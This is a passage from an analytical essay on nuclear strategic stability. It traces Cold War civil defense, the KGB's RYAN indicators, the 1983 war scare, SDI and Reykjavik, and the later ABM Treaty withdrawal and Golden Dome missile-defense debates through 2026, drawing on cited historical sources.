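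In 1982 President Reagan proposed spending $4.2 billion on civil defense over seven years. The National Interest's *Russia And America Barely Avoided An Horrific Nuclear War In 1983* recounts that T. K. Jones, by then a senior Pentagon official, told a reporter that with adequate civil defense the United States could recover from a nuclear war in "two to four years." Six years earlier, American analysts had quoted similar claims from Soviet manuals as proof of Soviet intentions. Soviet readers of the interview could have drawn the same conclusion about American intentions, and from a better-placed source, since Jones was a senior official.

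Congress gave Reagan much less money for civil defense than he requested, and many local governments would not cooperate with plans to evacuate cities. In 1981 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, rejected its relocation plan and published a booklet telling residents that there was nowhere to hide from nuclear war. Dozens of other towns and counties also refused. Some officials objected that nobody could evacuate and feed so many people. Others argued that a plan for surviving nuclear war would make leaders more willing to risk one. FEMA could not relocate city residents without local police, bus drivers and host towns, and it had given up the idea by the mid-1980s.

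Outside civil defense, the clearest American response to the Soviet program was the Pentagon's targeting of the leadership bunkers. In 1980 Carter approved a new targeting directive that put more emphasis on the Soviet command system. The bunkers drew American weapons, as the interceptors around Moscow had. No one has documented a comparable effect on American forces from the shelters for ordinary workers.

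### What the KGB looked for

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told a closed conference that the new American administration was preparing for nuclear war. He announced a joint effort by the KGB and Soviet military intelligence, called RYAN after the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain, passed on instructions that Moscow sent there in February 1983.

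Those instructions set seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. Officers had to find out where officials and civilians might shelter or evacuate to, and how much blood the blood banks held. CrimeReads' *Oleg Gordievsky the Greatest Spy You've Never Heard Of* quotes an order to locate blood donor centers, record the prices they paid and report any unexpected rise at once. It treats the order as a ridiculous misunderstanding, since British donors got only a biscuit and a drink. The order made more sense in the United States, where companies paid people for plasma.

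Nate Jones points out in *The 1983 War Scare* (2013) that the published version of the instructions reproduces only the first page of the original, so readers have to trust an English translation for the rest. A second document largely removes this doubt. The East German secret police kept a translation of the KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), which also lists shelters, hospitals and blood donation. Its civil defense section has 12 general signs and 23 detailed ones.

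| Subject | Signs of an imminent attack |
| --- | --- |
| Organization | FEMA and its regional offices change to wartime operation; the United States and NATO hold large civil defense exercises |
| Shelters | Staff clear out unneeded objects, check air filters and electricity, and restock food and water |
| Hospitals | Military hospitals add beds; hospitals discharge as many patients as they can; mobile hospitals appear |
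| Blood | Publicity campaigns recruit donors; collection spreads to suburbs and rural areas; blood banks move to safer places |
| Workplaces | Important factories vaccinate their staff and distribute protective gear |
| Evacuation | Authorities prepare roads, move vehicles out of likely target areas, send away military families and begin evacuating civilians |
| Valuables | The largest museums close, perhaps on the pretext of repairs |

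Eleven of the 23 detailed signs concern hospitals or blood. The reasoning was that a government planning to attack would expect retaliation and prepare its people first. Nitze had reasoned the same way about a Soviet evacuation. By 1985 the CIA was also compiling a list of warning signs in the Warsaw Pact countries, but the released memorandum is too heavily censored to show whether the list included civil defense.

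Most of the signs on the KGB's list are sudden changes. For example, the list includes a government suddenly checking all its shelters' air filters, but not a shelter simply having a working filter. This is partly because the KGB wanted warning of an imminent attack, so the list does not show what Soviet officials thought of American shelters in general. The 1983 instructions do suggest that officers recorded where the shelters were and the price of blood on ordinary days so that they could recognize unusual changes.

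Some of the signs on the 1984 list were bound to mislead, because peacetime emergencies could produce them too. In late 1976, the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people in about ten weeks because it feared an influenza epidemic. An officer using the list would have had reason to report such a campaign, particularly if it started with essential workers. A major earthquake would bring FEMA into action, fill the hospitals and produce appeals for blood. Gordievsky described officers sending alarming reports that they did not believe because Moscow had asked for them, so an officer had little to gain by explaining that a blood drive was routine.

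### How frightened Moscow was in 1983

In early November 1983, at the end of months of larger maneuvers, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which commanders practiced moving from conventional to nuclear war. The National Security Archive (2013) found several differences from earlier years, including the arrival of 19,000 American soldiers on 170 flights that kept radio silence. Some Soviet officials apparently feared that the maneuvers could hide a real attack.

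Historians disagree about how serious the 1983 war scare was. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which had access to secret files, reviewed the episode in 1990 and concluded that Soviet leaders had really believed the United States was seeking the ability to strike first. It also concluded that Washington might unintentionally have put relations "on a hair trigger" (quoted in The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983*, 2015). The board criticized American analysts for writing so confidently about Soviet intentions when they had almost no intelligence on them.

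The historian Simon Miles argued in the *Journal of Cold War Studies* in 2020 that the Able Archer scare was largely a myth. Using records from former Warsaw Pact countries, he found that their officers knew Able Archer was an exercise and saw no sign of an approaching attack. RYAN was still taking shape in 1983 and was not yet the system that later accounts describe. The East German files give him some support, since most of their RYAN documents do not mention Able Archer (Strategic Study India, 2014).

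The National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"* (2021) published evidence suggesting at least some Soviet alarm. Intercepted signals showed that the Soviet 4th Air Army had gone on alert during the Able Archer exercise and prepared to use nuclear weapons immediately. General Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence officer, saw the signs and chose not to escalate. The alert does not prove that Moscow expected war that week, because commanders who thought an attack unlikely could have ordered it as a precaution.

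The evidence for a more general fear is better. The National Security Archive's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare* (2018) includes warnings at the level of the Politburo, the top Soviet leadership, about the danger from NATO's autumn exercises. But notes of a Politburo meeting in August 1983 show the Soviet leader, Andropov, planning a propaganda campaign against new American missiles in Europe. Nate Jones concludes that Soviet leaders were both afraid and willing to exploit the fear, which seems right. Miles is probably also right that few of them thought war was imminent in November.

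American civil defense explains very little of this fear. Soviet officials worried much more about the Pershing II missiles, which they thought could reach Moscow in about six minutes, and about American military probes of their air and sea defenses. Reagan's rhetoric, his plan for a missile shield, and memories of the German surprise attack in 1941 added to the fear. RYAN began in 1981, before Reagan announced his civil defense program. No published document shows the Soviet Union building a weapon or raising an alert because of FEMA's plans.

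The PFIAB listed an "unprecedented emphasis on civil defense exercises" among the Soviet changes during the scare, along with the recall of reservists and the end of the army's usual help with the harvest. The board took this as evidence that Soviet leaders were frightened, whereas in 1976 Goure and T. K. Jones had taken Soviet civil defense as evidence that they were confident. The exercises are consistent with both interpretations, so they don't show which is right.

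### Standing programs and sudden moves

A *standing program* consists of the shelters, stocks and plans a country keeps in peacetime. A *sudden move* is a step, such as an evacuation, that a government takes within days because it thinks war may be close. Both can save lives, but a rival learns much more from a sudden move.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the other side is about to attack. An old shelter program would exist whether or not an attack was coming, so it gives him no reason to change his estimate. Then the other side starts to evacuate. If a government planning an attack would evacuate 50 percent of the time, and one that was only frightened would do so 5 percent of the time, his estimate should rise to about 9 percent. In the earlier example without defenses, striking first became the better choice at 10 percent. The numbers are invented, but they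 show how one or two further ambiguous signs could push a frightened leader past the threshold.

An evacuation can also frighten the other government into evacuating its own cities, which the first government may then take as confirmation of its fears. Crisis relocation would have encouraged this, because its supporters wanted a president to be able to answer a Soviet evacuation with an American one. The KGB listed an American evacuation among the signs of a coming attack. Kent's case for sending submarines to sea early in a crisis does not apply to evacuation, because evacuation mainly reduces what the evacuating side has to lose.

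Standing civil defense programs can be dangerous even though they are less alarming than a sudden evacuation. They make such an evacuation possible, because no government could empty a large city in three days without buses, assigned villages and trained staff. A country with good blast shelters beneath every city would not need to evacuate, so it would alarm its rival less in a crisis, but it could also attack without giving several days' warning. Neither superpower came close to having that many shelters. The CIA expected the Soviet Union to have blast shelters for 15 to 30 percent of its city dwellers by 1985, and because the cities were growing, more people than before would still have had to leave.

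## Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, 1983–1991

In a speech on March 23, 1983, President Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to destroy ballistic missiles in flight, so that Americans and their allies would no longer depend on the threat of retaliation for their safety. In the text published by the Center for History and New Media, he acknowledged the main objection, that defenses "paired with offensive systems" can look like part of "an aggressive policy". The United States was about to create such a pairing, since it was also modernizing its long-range nuclear forces and preparing to put Pershing II missiles in Europe.

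Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, answered within four days. He told Pravda that the United States wanted to be able to strike first and leave the Soviet Union unable to retaliate. He added that the two countries had established an inseparable link between offensive and defensive weapons when they negotiated the ABM Treaty. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* described his tone as the sharpest from a top Soviet leader for some time. The embassy attributed the tone partly to other quarrels, including Reagan's speech earlier that month calling the Soviet Union the focus of evil in the world.

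The American and Soviet governments each suspected that the other wanted imperfect missile defenses for use after a first strike. In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017), the arms control specialist Pavel Podvig quotes an American intelligence estimate from the period, according to which Soviet leaders would not trust their defenses against a full American attack but would value them against retaliation weakened by a Soviet first strike.

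### What the program proposed

Reagan had described an aim but not a system to achieve it. According to the Department of Defense, more than 50 scientists and engineers then assessed whether the aim was feasible and planned a research program. Reagan formally established the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, in January 1984.

An account from the mid-1980s published by the Nautilus Institute (2012) lists lasers, particle beams, missiles and electromagnetic "rail guns" as the space-based technologies under study, and gives a projected cost of about $26 billion for the first six years. The defense would have several layers, so that warheads that escaped one would meet the next. The most important layer would attack missiles while their engines were still burning. A rising missile is bright and easy to find, and destroying it also destroys all the warheads and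 decoys it carries. Attacking at this stage would have avoided having to tell warheads from decoy balloons in space, but it required weapons that could reach a missile within minutes of launch, many of them in orbit.

The program was mainly meant to defend cities. The State Department's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985) stated that the program's goal could not simply be to protect American retaliatory forces, although the same technology would also help them survive. The administration had meanwhile lowered its claims about performance, and now described a shield that might let some missiles through but would still strengthen deterrence. Such a shield protects silos much better than cities, so Soviet planners had to judge a program that officials described in two different ways.

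The Soviets also had no system to examine. American officials expected to decide no earlier than the early 1990s whether to develop one, and none ever entered service. A Soviet commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of lasers and other beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The Soviet Union had canceled its own work on laser missile defense in 1978.

### Nitze's tests

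Nitze, who had warned in 1976 about Soviet civil defense, was now the administration's senior adviser on arms control. In a February 1985 speech in Philadelphia, he said that before deployment, any American missile defense would have to work, be able to survive an attack on itself, and be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that expanding the defense must cost less than overcoming it.

The survival test concerned crisis stability. Time reported Nitze's warning that vulnerable defenses would be "tempting targets". A satellite follows a predictable path and is hard to protect. If each side's defense depended on a few satellites that the other could destroy, the side that fired first in a crisis would remove its rival's defense and keep its own.

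The cost test concerned arms-race stability and restates Jervis's question of how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends. Suppose the Soviet Union can add a warhead for $10 million, while the United States must spend $30 million to stop one. If the United States spends $3 billion on a defense that stops 100 warheads, the Soviet Union can add 100 more for $1 billion, and as many will get through as would have without the defense. Soviet planners would have strong reason to do this, and each round would leave the United States poorer and the Soviet arsenal larger. If stopping a warhead costs only $5 million, the United States can build the same defense for $500 million and offset the $1 billion Soviet response for another $500 million, which makes adding warheads a losing strategy.

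But the attacker chooses how to respond. If the Soviet Union can make a convincing decoy for $100,000 and the United States must spend $5 million to shoot at each object, the attacker has a fifty-to-one cost advantage, even though the defense passed the test against warheads. A government that fears losing its deterrent might also keep paying for a losing strategy.

The bigger gap in Nitze's tests was that they did not address Andropov's objection. A shield that passed them, being hard to destroy and cheap to expand, would be ideal for a country that wanted to strike first and escape retaliation. The State Department replied that the two superpowers would "jointly manage" a move toward defenses that "threaten no one", an aim the engineer Eric Drexler shared in his proposal for "active shields". But the department also insisted that the Soviet Union would have no veto, so Soviet planners would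 have to rely on American goodwill just as the shield began to work.

Supporters of SDI disliked Nitze's tests for a different reason. Daniel Graham, a retired general who lobbied for missile defense, claimed that Nitze had put them in to kill the program. William Burns, a general who had worked for Nitze, replied that they would kill only a hasty deployment of something nobody understood. *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter in a biography of Nitze, reports both views. Burns's reading better fits Nitze's plan, which called for ten years of deep cuts in nuclear weapons, then a gradual shift to non-nuclear defenses and perhaps the elimination of nuclear weapons.

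### The offer to share

When Reagan first met Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, in Geneva in November 1985, he offered to share the technology. If both countries had the shield, neither could use it to attack the other with impunity. According to the Nuclear Museum, Gorbachev did not believe the offer. When Reagan repeated it in Reykjavik, Gorbachev replied that the United States would not even share milking machines.

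Savranskaya and Blanton (2006), in *The Reykjavik File*, a guide to documents from both governments, consider Reagan's offer to share the shield technology apparently sincere. They suggest that Gorbachev might have done better to accept it, which would have put pressure on Reagan to deliver. But Gorbachev would have had to accept the shield before knowing whether the technology would arrive. There would be nothing to share until after Reagan left office, so later presidents would have to keep a promise they had not made. They would also have had a strong military reason to break it, since an enemy who knows exactly how a shield works can learn how to defeat it. Savranskaya and Blanton themselves expect that the American military and foreign policy establishment would have fiercely opposed sharing.

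### Reykjavik

The two leaders met in Iceland on October 11 and 12, 1986. American officials expected only to prepare for a later summit, but Gorbachev arrived with proposals to halve long-range nuclear forces and remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe. By the second day the leaders were discussing much deeper cuts. In a transcript published by the National Security Archive, Secretary of State George Shultz proposes eliminating all strategic offensive weapons and all offensive ballistic missiles by the end of 1996.

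Reagan and Gorbachev failed to agree because of SDI. Gorbachev wanted both countries to promise that, for ten years, they would stay in the ABM Treaty and confine research on space defenses to the laboratory. Reagan refused. Gorbachev later wrote that he could not eliminate weapons on Earth while opening an arms race in space, and Reagan wrote in his diary that Gorbachev "wanted language that would have killed SDI". The writer Christopher Klein quotes both explanations.

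Reagan saw the shield as insurance in a disarmed world, in case a madman obtained a nuclear missile. He compared it to keeping gas masks after a ban on chemical weapons, and Gorbachev complained that he was hearing about the gas masks for the tenth time. Gorbachev feared that the United States would use the shield to support a first strike. Deep cuts made this fear more reasonable, because the same shield could stop a larger share of a smaller Soviet arsenal. A shield able to stop 300 warheads would stop 3 percent of a force of 10,000, 30 percent of a force of 1,000, and all of a force of 300.

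Some American officials had already seen that SDI was hard to combine with deep arms cuts. In February 1985 Deputy Secretary of State Kenneth Dam wrote in a private note that both were "articles of faith with the President", and that the government's usual procedures could not reconcile them. In the State Department's *Editorial Note*, which reprints this, Dam also reports the Soviet argument that if SDI went ahead, the Soviet Union would have to enlarge its missile force instead of reducing it.

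During the night between the two days of talks at Reykjavik, the Soviet adviser Georgy Arbatov told Nitze that the American proposals required "an exceptional level of trust". Within three weeks, Soviet leaders had moved some way toward the American position. Politburo notes from October 30 show them discussing whether and when to reveal that they would allow tests in the air and at ground sites, but not in space. By then the Iran-Contra scandal was about to weaken Reagan. The American military also objected that giving up ballistic missiles would require a large increase in spending on conventional forces. SDI blocked agreement at Reykjavik, but even without SDI, the leaders might have failed to carry out such a radical deal.

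### What Moscow funded

Podvig found that Soviet officials at first did much less about SDI than their speeches suggested. The Soviet Military Industrial Commission held about 20 meetings in the third quarter of 1983, and none dealt with anything he could connect to Reagan's initiative. In August 1983 Andropov proposed a treaty banning weapons in space and suspended Soviet tests of anti-satellite weapons, but both steps continued earlier Soviet efforts. In November 1984 the Soviet Union approved an air-launched anti-satellite rocket in response to a similar American weapon that was not part of SDI.

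The Soviet defense industry, unlike the political leaders, welcomed SDI because it helped justify requests for money. On July 15, 1985, the government approved two large research programs. D-20 covered ground-based missile defenses, including improvements to the system around Moscow, and SK-1000 covered defenses and anti-satellite weapons in space. Together they were supposed to give the Soviet Union the technical basis for a layered defense by 1995, without committing it to build one. Most of the projects had existed before 1985, so the decision was a smaller response to Reagan than it appeared. The industry had included the Mir space station and nearly every Soviet satellite and launch rocket in SK-1000, probably to protect their funding.

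Skif, a project to put an anti-satellite laser in orbit, shows how the policy changed. It began in 1976 but had produced no hardware by 1984, partly because its designers lacked a suitable laser. The July 1985 decision called for a test flight as early as 1986, although the spacecraft would be little more than a mockup. By early 1987, after Reykjavik, Soviet leaders worried that a weapons test in space would undermine their own case against such tests. They canceled the experiments in releasing and tracking targets and approved the launch only at the last moment. The rocket lifted off on May 15, but a software error kept the spacecraft from reaching orbit. Work on its successor had stopped by September.

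Soviet planners had meanwhile found a cheaper approach. Two days after Reykjavik, the Politburo asked for faster work on ways to defeat an American shield. The resulting programs, approved in 1987, covered engines with shorter burn times, missiles that rotated so that a laser could not heat one spot, new decoys, and weapons to destroy the American satellites. Engineers also studied fitting the largest Soviet missile with eight separate second stages, to turn one target into eight during the first minutes of flight.

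Soviet estimates put the cost of the planned anti-satellite program at about 5 percent of D-20's and less than 1 percent of SK-1000's. These ratios exaggerate how cheap it was to defeat SDI, since SK-1000 included so much of the Soviet space program, and they compare two sets of Soviet projects instead of a Soviet countermeasure with the American shield. But most of the countermeasures used proven technology, and none had to be ready before the United States deployed something. The Soviet Union planned to change its missiles and silos only if arms control failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty, and it never carried out those plans.

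Podvig argues that these plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to reduce their forces. At the Washington summit in December 1987, they effectively stopped insisting on limits to SDI and signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles. The two governments also agreed that month on a basic formula for the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, according to War on the Rocks. American research on SDI continued during this period. Soviet engineers' belief that they could defeat the system reassured Soviet leaders more than Reagan's promises did.

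### Did SDI help end the Cold War?

Some of Reagan's admirers draw a different conclusion from these treaties. Podvig cites Peter Schweizer and others, who argue that SDI forced Soviet leaders to make concessions by confronting them with a technological race their economy could not sustain. Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, makes a weaker claim in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, where he says he has always felt that the program played some role in the end of the Cold War.

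Military spending burdened the Soviet economy, but Podvig found no evidence that SDI added much to that burden. The most expensive Soviet projects had begun before SDI, and most of the others never went beyond research on paper. Soviet officials did not make moving resources from the military to civilians a priority until about 1988, after they had made the main decisions about SDI. Because Podvig considers Soviet cost figures unreliable, he relied mainly on which weapons the Soviet Union tested and deployed.

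A better argument is that SDI gave the United States something to bargain with, but Podvig found no sign that the Soviet Union ever considered cutting its own forces in exchange for limits on it. The Washington Post argued in a July 1986 editorial that SDI had deeply alarmed Soviet leaders, and that Reagan could trade limits on it for deep cuts in their land-based missiles. *The Strategic Concept* similarly argues that Soviet leaders' return to negotiations in 1985 proved critics such as McNamara wrong to call the program destabilizing. By Podvig's account, however, the Soviet Union returned without significantly changing its 1983 positions, and was prepared to postpone cuts until the Americans reconsidered. Reagan never traded the program away, and the treaties came after the Soviet Union had dropped its demand for limits on it.

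Podvig's evidence comes largely from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the Communist Party secretary responsible for the defense industry. Such papers are a better record of programs and meetings than of private fears, and SDI may have strengthened Gorbachev's sense that the Soviet Union was falling behind. But he had other reasons to think so and to want to spend less on weapons. He also had a domestic reason to seek limits on SDI, because he could not be sure of controlling his own defense industry while the American program continued.

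SDI had harmful effects even though treaties followed it. American officials had hoped that the prospect of a shield would discourage the Soviet Union from investing in missiles, but Soviet designers began work on missiles that could get past one. A few Soviet projects outlived the arms talks. In 1990 the Soviet Union tested an anti-satellite interceptor and a gliding warhead that could maneuver through the atmosphere to avoid defenses, and in 1991 it put an improved anti-satellite system into service. Podvig thinks that if negotiations had failed, Soviet countermeasures would have made the nuclear balance less stable whether or not the American technology worked. Soviet planners had also considered what might happen after negotiations succeeded. In one of the four scenarios they analyzed in early 1987, both countries cut their forces by half and the United States then withdrew from all its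 arms control treaties.

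## From the end of the ABM Treaty to Golden Dome, 2002–2026

In 2002 the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty, which was part of what Soviet planners had imagined in 1987. By then the United States and Russia had both cut their nuclear forces deeply. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice in December 2001, arguing that the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against terrorists and against "rogue states", such as North Korea, that might acquire long-range missiles. According to the Atlantic Council's *For homeland missile defense, think Golden Zones, not a Golden Dome*, American policy since the National Missile Defense Act of 1999 had been to seek a limited defense against smaller states and rely on nuclear deterrence against Russia and China.

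President Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. In May 2002, shortly before it took effect, he and Bush signed a treaty to cut each side's deployed long-range warheads to 2,200 or fewer. But the day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia announced it no longer felt bound by START II, which had never entered into force. The agreement would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads, including the largest Russian ones, which are especially good at overwhelming a defense. Losing that ban was the clearest immediate harm from leaving the ABM Treaty. Both sides' deployed warheads kept falling for years, and the arms race that many critics had predicted did not follow.

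### Forty-four interceptors

The United States put its first interceptors in Alaska in 2004, and by the end of 2017 it had 44 there and in California. Each releases a device that destroys a warhead by colliding with it in space, where it could hit a decoy balloon instead. If commanders fired four interceptors at each warhead to allow for misses, 44 would be enough for 11 of the roughly 1,500 warheads Russia had deployed.

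Even 11 is probably too high. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, cite a forecast that for the next 15 years, even after planned improvements, the system will not reliably stop more than a few missiles that carry simple countermeasures. Frederick Lamb is a physicist at the University of Illinois, and Laura Grego works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which has long criticized missile defense. They add that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defenses in about seventy years without demonstrating that any of them could intercept a single warhead under the conditions of a nuclear attack. Interceptors have hit targets in tests, but under conditions chosen by the testers.

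The existing interceptors gave Russian planners little reason to fear. The end of the treaty mattered more for future defenses, since the United States could now add interceptors, put them on ships or in orbit, and build radars wherever it liked. In 2020, in a test the ABM Treaty would have prohibited, an American warship used an interceptor developed against shorter-range missiles to destroy a target that imitated an intercontinental missile.

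### The weapons Putin presented in 2018

In a speech on March 1, 2018, Putin presented several new weapons as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. Most could avoid missile defenses in some way, but Russia had other reasons for building several of them.

| Weapon | How it would avoid a defense | What else explains it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sarmat, a heavy intercontinental missile | Carries many warheads and decoys, and could approach over the South Pole | Russia needed to replace an aging Soviet missile that a Ukrainian factory had built |
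| Avangard, a gliding warhead | Maneuvers in the upper atmosphere, below the reach of interceptors in space | Soviet engineers tested a similar design in 1990 |
| Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile | Flies low and can take a very long way around | Prestige, and perhaps the interests of its designers |
| Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo | Travels underwater | Soviet designers had proposed a giant nuclear torpedo in the 1950s |
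| Kinzhal, a missile launched from aircraft | Flies fast and maneuvers | It is useful in a regional war, and Russia has fired it at Ukraine |

*The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* (Lamb and Grego 2026) argues that the withdrawal and the interceptors that followed gave Russia and China a powerful incentive to develop such weapons, and cites Putin's speech as evidence. But a government that wanted new weapons for other reasons would also blame the United States for them, and Putin was speaking less than three weeks before a Russian presidential election.

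The designs are better evidence than the speech. A missile that flies around the world at low altitude, or a torpedo that crosses an ocean, is a slow and awkward way to deliver a nuclear weapon. Such weapons make military sense mainly for a country that fears its ordinary missiles may eventually be stopped. Avangard is also clearly connected to missile defense, although the work behind it began in response to Reagan's program, not Bush's. Sarmat and Kinzhal would probably exist in some form even if the treaty had survived.

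Missile defense explains the kinds of weapon Russia developed much better than it explains the size of the arsenal. The New START treaty, which Russia and the United States signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Russia said when it signed that it might withdraw if American defenses grew enough to threaten its forces, but it accepted the limit and paid for a few exotic weapons instead of a larger force.

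### Why China built more missiles

American defenses were a bigger problem for China than for Russia. In 2002 China had about 20 missiles that could reach the continental United States, each with one warhead. If an American first strike had left five of them, the 44 interceptors could in theory have stopped all five. China was in much the same position as Britain when the Soviet Union built its defenses around Moscow. Even a few dozen interceptors gave China a good reason to want more warheads, decoys and mobile launchers.

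The timing suggests that something other than American missile defense drove China's later buildup. In 2021, when the American interceptor force had barely grown for years, satellite photographs revealed the largest expansion, with hundreds of new missile silos under construction in western and northern China. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* cites an estimate that China now has 460 intercontinental missiles and 300 silos, and interprets China's recent military conduct as an effort to limit American power and threaten Taiwan.

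That interpretation is compatible with a fear of American defenses. A larger arsenal could both discourage the United States from defending Taiwan and ensure that enough missiles survive a first strike to overwhelm the interceptors. American satellites and precise conventional weapons had also become better at finding and destroying launchers, which gave Chinese planners more reason to worry about survival. Xi Jinping has also said that he wants a world-class military, which for many governments includes a large nuclear force. Missile defense probably made Chinese leaders more willing to build, but 44 interceptors alone seem unlikely to account for 300 silos.

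### What Golden Dome would protect

On January 27, 2025, President Donald Trump ordered a defense against missile attacks by "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", ending the policy of 1999. The order covered ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons. It called for interceptors in space and ways to destroy an enemy's missiles before launch. The program soon became known as Golden Dome.

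The order combined city defense and force defense. It promised to protect citizens and critical infrastructure and to "guarantee" America's second-strike capability. Cold War stability theorists would have welcomed force defense but worried about city defense, especially when combined with a plan to attack missiles on the ground.

The program's director, General Michael Guetlein, described something smaller on September 17, 2026. The first stage would connect existing systems to defend against an attack by a rogue state or a "decapitation" strike, a surprise attack meant to kill a country's leaders before they can order retaliation. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), Guetlein was the first Pentagon official to explain publicly in any detail how the program would carry out the order.

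| Version | What it would defend against | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trump's order, January 2025 | Every kind of missile attack, by any country | No figure in the order |
| The Congressional Budget Office's hypothetical system, May 2026 | A full attack by a country such as North Korea, or a small one by Russia or China | $1.2 trillion over 20 years |
| The Pentagon's first stage, due by 2028 | Decapitation and rogue-state attacks | Part of $185 billion over 10 years |
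| The Pentagon's second stage, due by 2035 | No published limit; it would use directed-energy weapons and other technology not yet ready | Part of the same $185 billion |

Defending the leadership is mostly force defense, because retaliation requires someone to order it. An enemy has less to gain from a surprise attack on Washington if interceptors are likely to stop it. But the same interceptors would protect the city's other residents, and a government planning to strike first would also want its leaders to survive.

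### How well it could work

Because the Pentagon had not published its plans, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress on costs, had to devise a hypothetical system to estimate costs. A CBO official later said that the Pentagon had also refused the office's requests for briefings. CBO's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) describes a system with one layer of interceptors in space and three on the ground.

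The space layer is the most expensive part. Its interceptors would attack a missile in the first three to five minutes of flight, while the missile's engines are still burning. To reach it in time, they would have to orbit only 300 to 500 kilometers up, where each satellite passes over any one launch site briefly. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) reports that engaging ten missiles launched at nearly the same time would therefore require 7,800 satellites. Drag from the thin air at that altitude would limit each satellite's life to about five years, so the United States would have to replace nearly 1,600 a year.

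This layer would cost $743 billion over 20 years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. It does very badly on Nitze's cost test. Even if a missile and its silo cost China $500 million, ten more would cost $5 billion. If the cost of the space layer grows in proportion to the number of missiles, matching those ten would cost the United States nearly 150 times as much. Lamb, in *The "Golden Dome"*, estimates that stopping ten solid-fuel missiles would take a still larger system, with 40,000 interceptors in orbit, if commanders have 30 seconds to decide whether to fire.

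The Pentagon's estimate is lower partly because it covers ten years instead of 20, but the CBO's system would still cost about three times as much per year. The CBO's analysts suggested that the Pentagon was planning a smaller system, expected to use money from other accounts, or both. Guetlein, however, told lawmakers that outside estimators "just take the cost of a legacy system and they multiply it out", according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). He hopes that new technology, including AI, will reduce the cost of each interception. He may be right about some components, but nobody outside the program can check.

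CBO's analysts concluded that their system could engage every missile in a small attack but "would be overwhelmed by a full-scale attack" from a major nuclear power. It might do better against a retaliation weakened by a first strike. Suppose an American first strike left China with 5 percent of its 460 missiles, or 23, each carrying three warheads. If the space layer destroyed ten of the missiles as they rose, the other 13 would release 39 warheads. The CBO's system includes 180 large ground-based interceptors, enough to fire four at each warhead, with more interceptors behind them. The example leaves out decoys and China's submarines and assumes a very successful first strike, so it greatly overstates how well the defense would perform. But it shows how a defense that could not stop a full attack might still matter to a Chinese planner.

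Some supporters want this ability. Lamb and Grego list the smaller attacks that advocates of a limited system hope to stop. Most are accidents, North Korean attacks, or small strikes meant to coerce the United States, but the list also includes "a ragged retaliation", which would ordinarily mean whatever an enemy could still fire after a U.S. attack.

### The end of New START and the joint statement

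New START expired in February 2026. The United States and Russia had already stopped inspecting each other's forces, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 while promising to stay within the treaty's limits. In September 2025, Putin offered to keep observing those limits for another year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump never formally answered, according to IENE's *Xi and Putin Signal United Front Against US in Beijing Talks* (2026). American opponents of an extension argued that the United States needed freedom to respond to China's buildup, which the treaty did not cover.

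Putin made his offer eight months after Trump ordered Golden Dome. A government that expected to lose its deterrent soon would be very unlikely to offer to keep its own force capped. The offer covered only a year, and Russia could have expanded its force afterwards, but the offer is still good evidence that Moscow did not regard Golden Dome as an immediate danger.

Its public language was much harsher. In May 2025 China and Russia issued a joint statement accusing the United States of seeking a first-strike capability. *China, Russia Sharpen 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Critique* (Liang, 2025) describes the statement as an extended criticism of the program. The two countries issued another on May 20, 2026, after Putin and Xi met in Beijing. In the text Reuters quoted, they called Golden Dome "an obvious threat to strategic stability" and objected to a system that would destroy missiles at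 every stage of flight "and before they are launched". They also appealed to the link between offensive and defensive weapons, as Andropov had in 1983.

The statement described Trump's order accurately, including the part about missiles still on the ground, and it came four months before Guetlein presented the smaller first stage. In it, China also endorsed freezing strategic arsenals at the New START ceilings, as the Polish research institute OSW (2026) points out, and Russia in turn supported China's refusal to join any nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow. The two governments thus asked the United States to limit its offensive and defensive weapons, while China accepted no limit on its own expansion. On the day of the statement, Russia released video of troops loading nuclear warheads onto mobile missile launchers during an exercise.

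It is too early to see much response to Golden Dome in either country's forces. In October 2025 Putin announced successful tests of Burevestnik and Poseidon, and Facini and Stewart (2025), in *We Might Regret Golden Dome's Greatest Ambition*, see such displays as a preview of what an overambitious shield would lead to. But Putin had already shown both weapons in 2018, so Golden Dome did not prompt their development.

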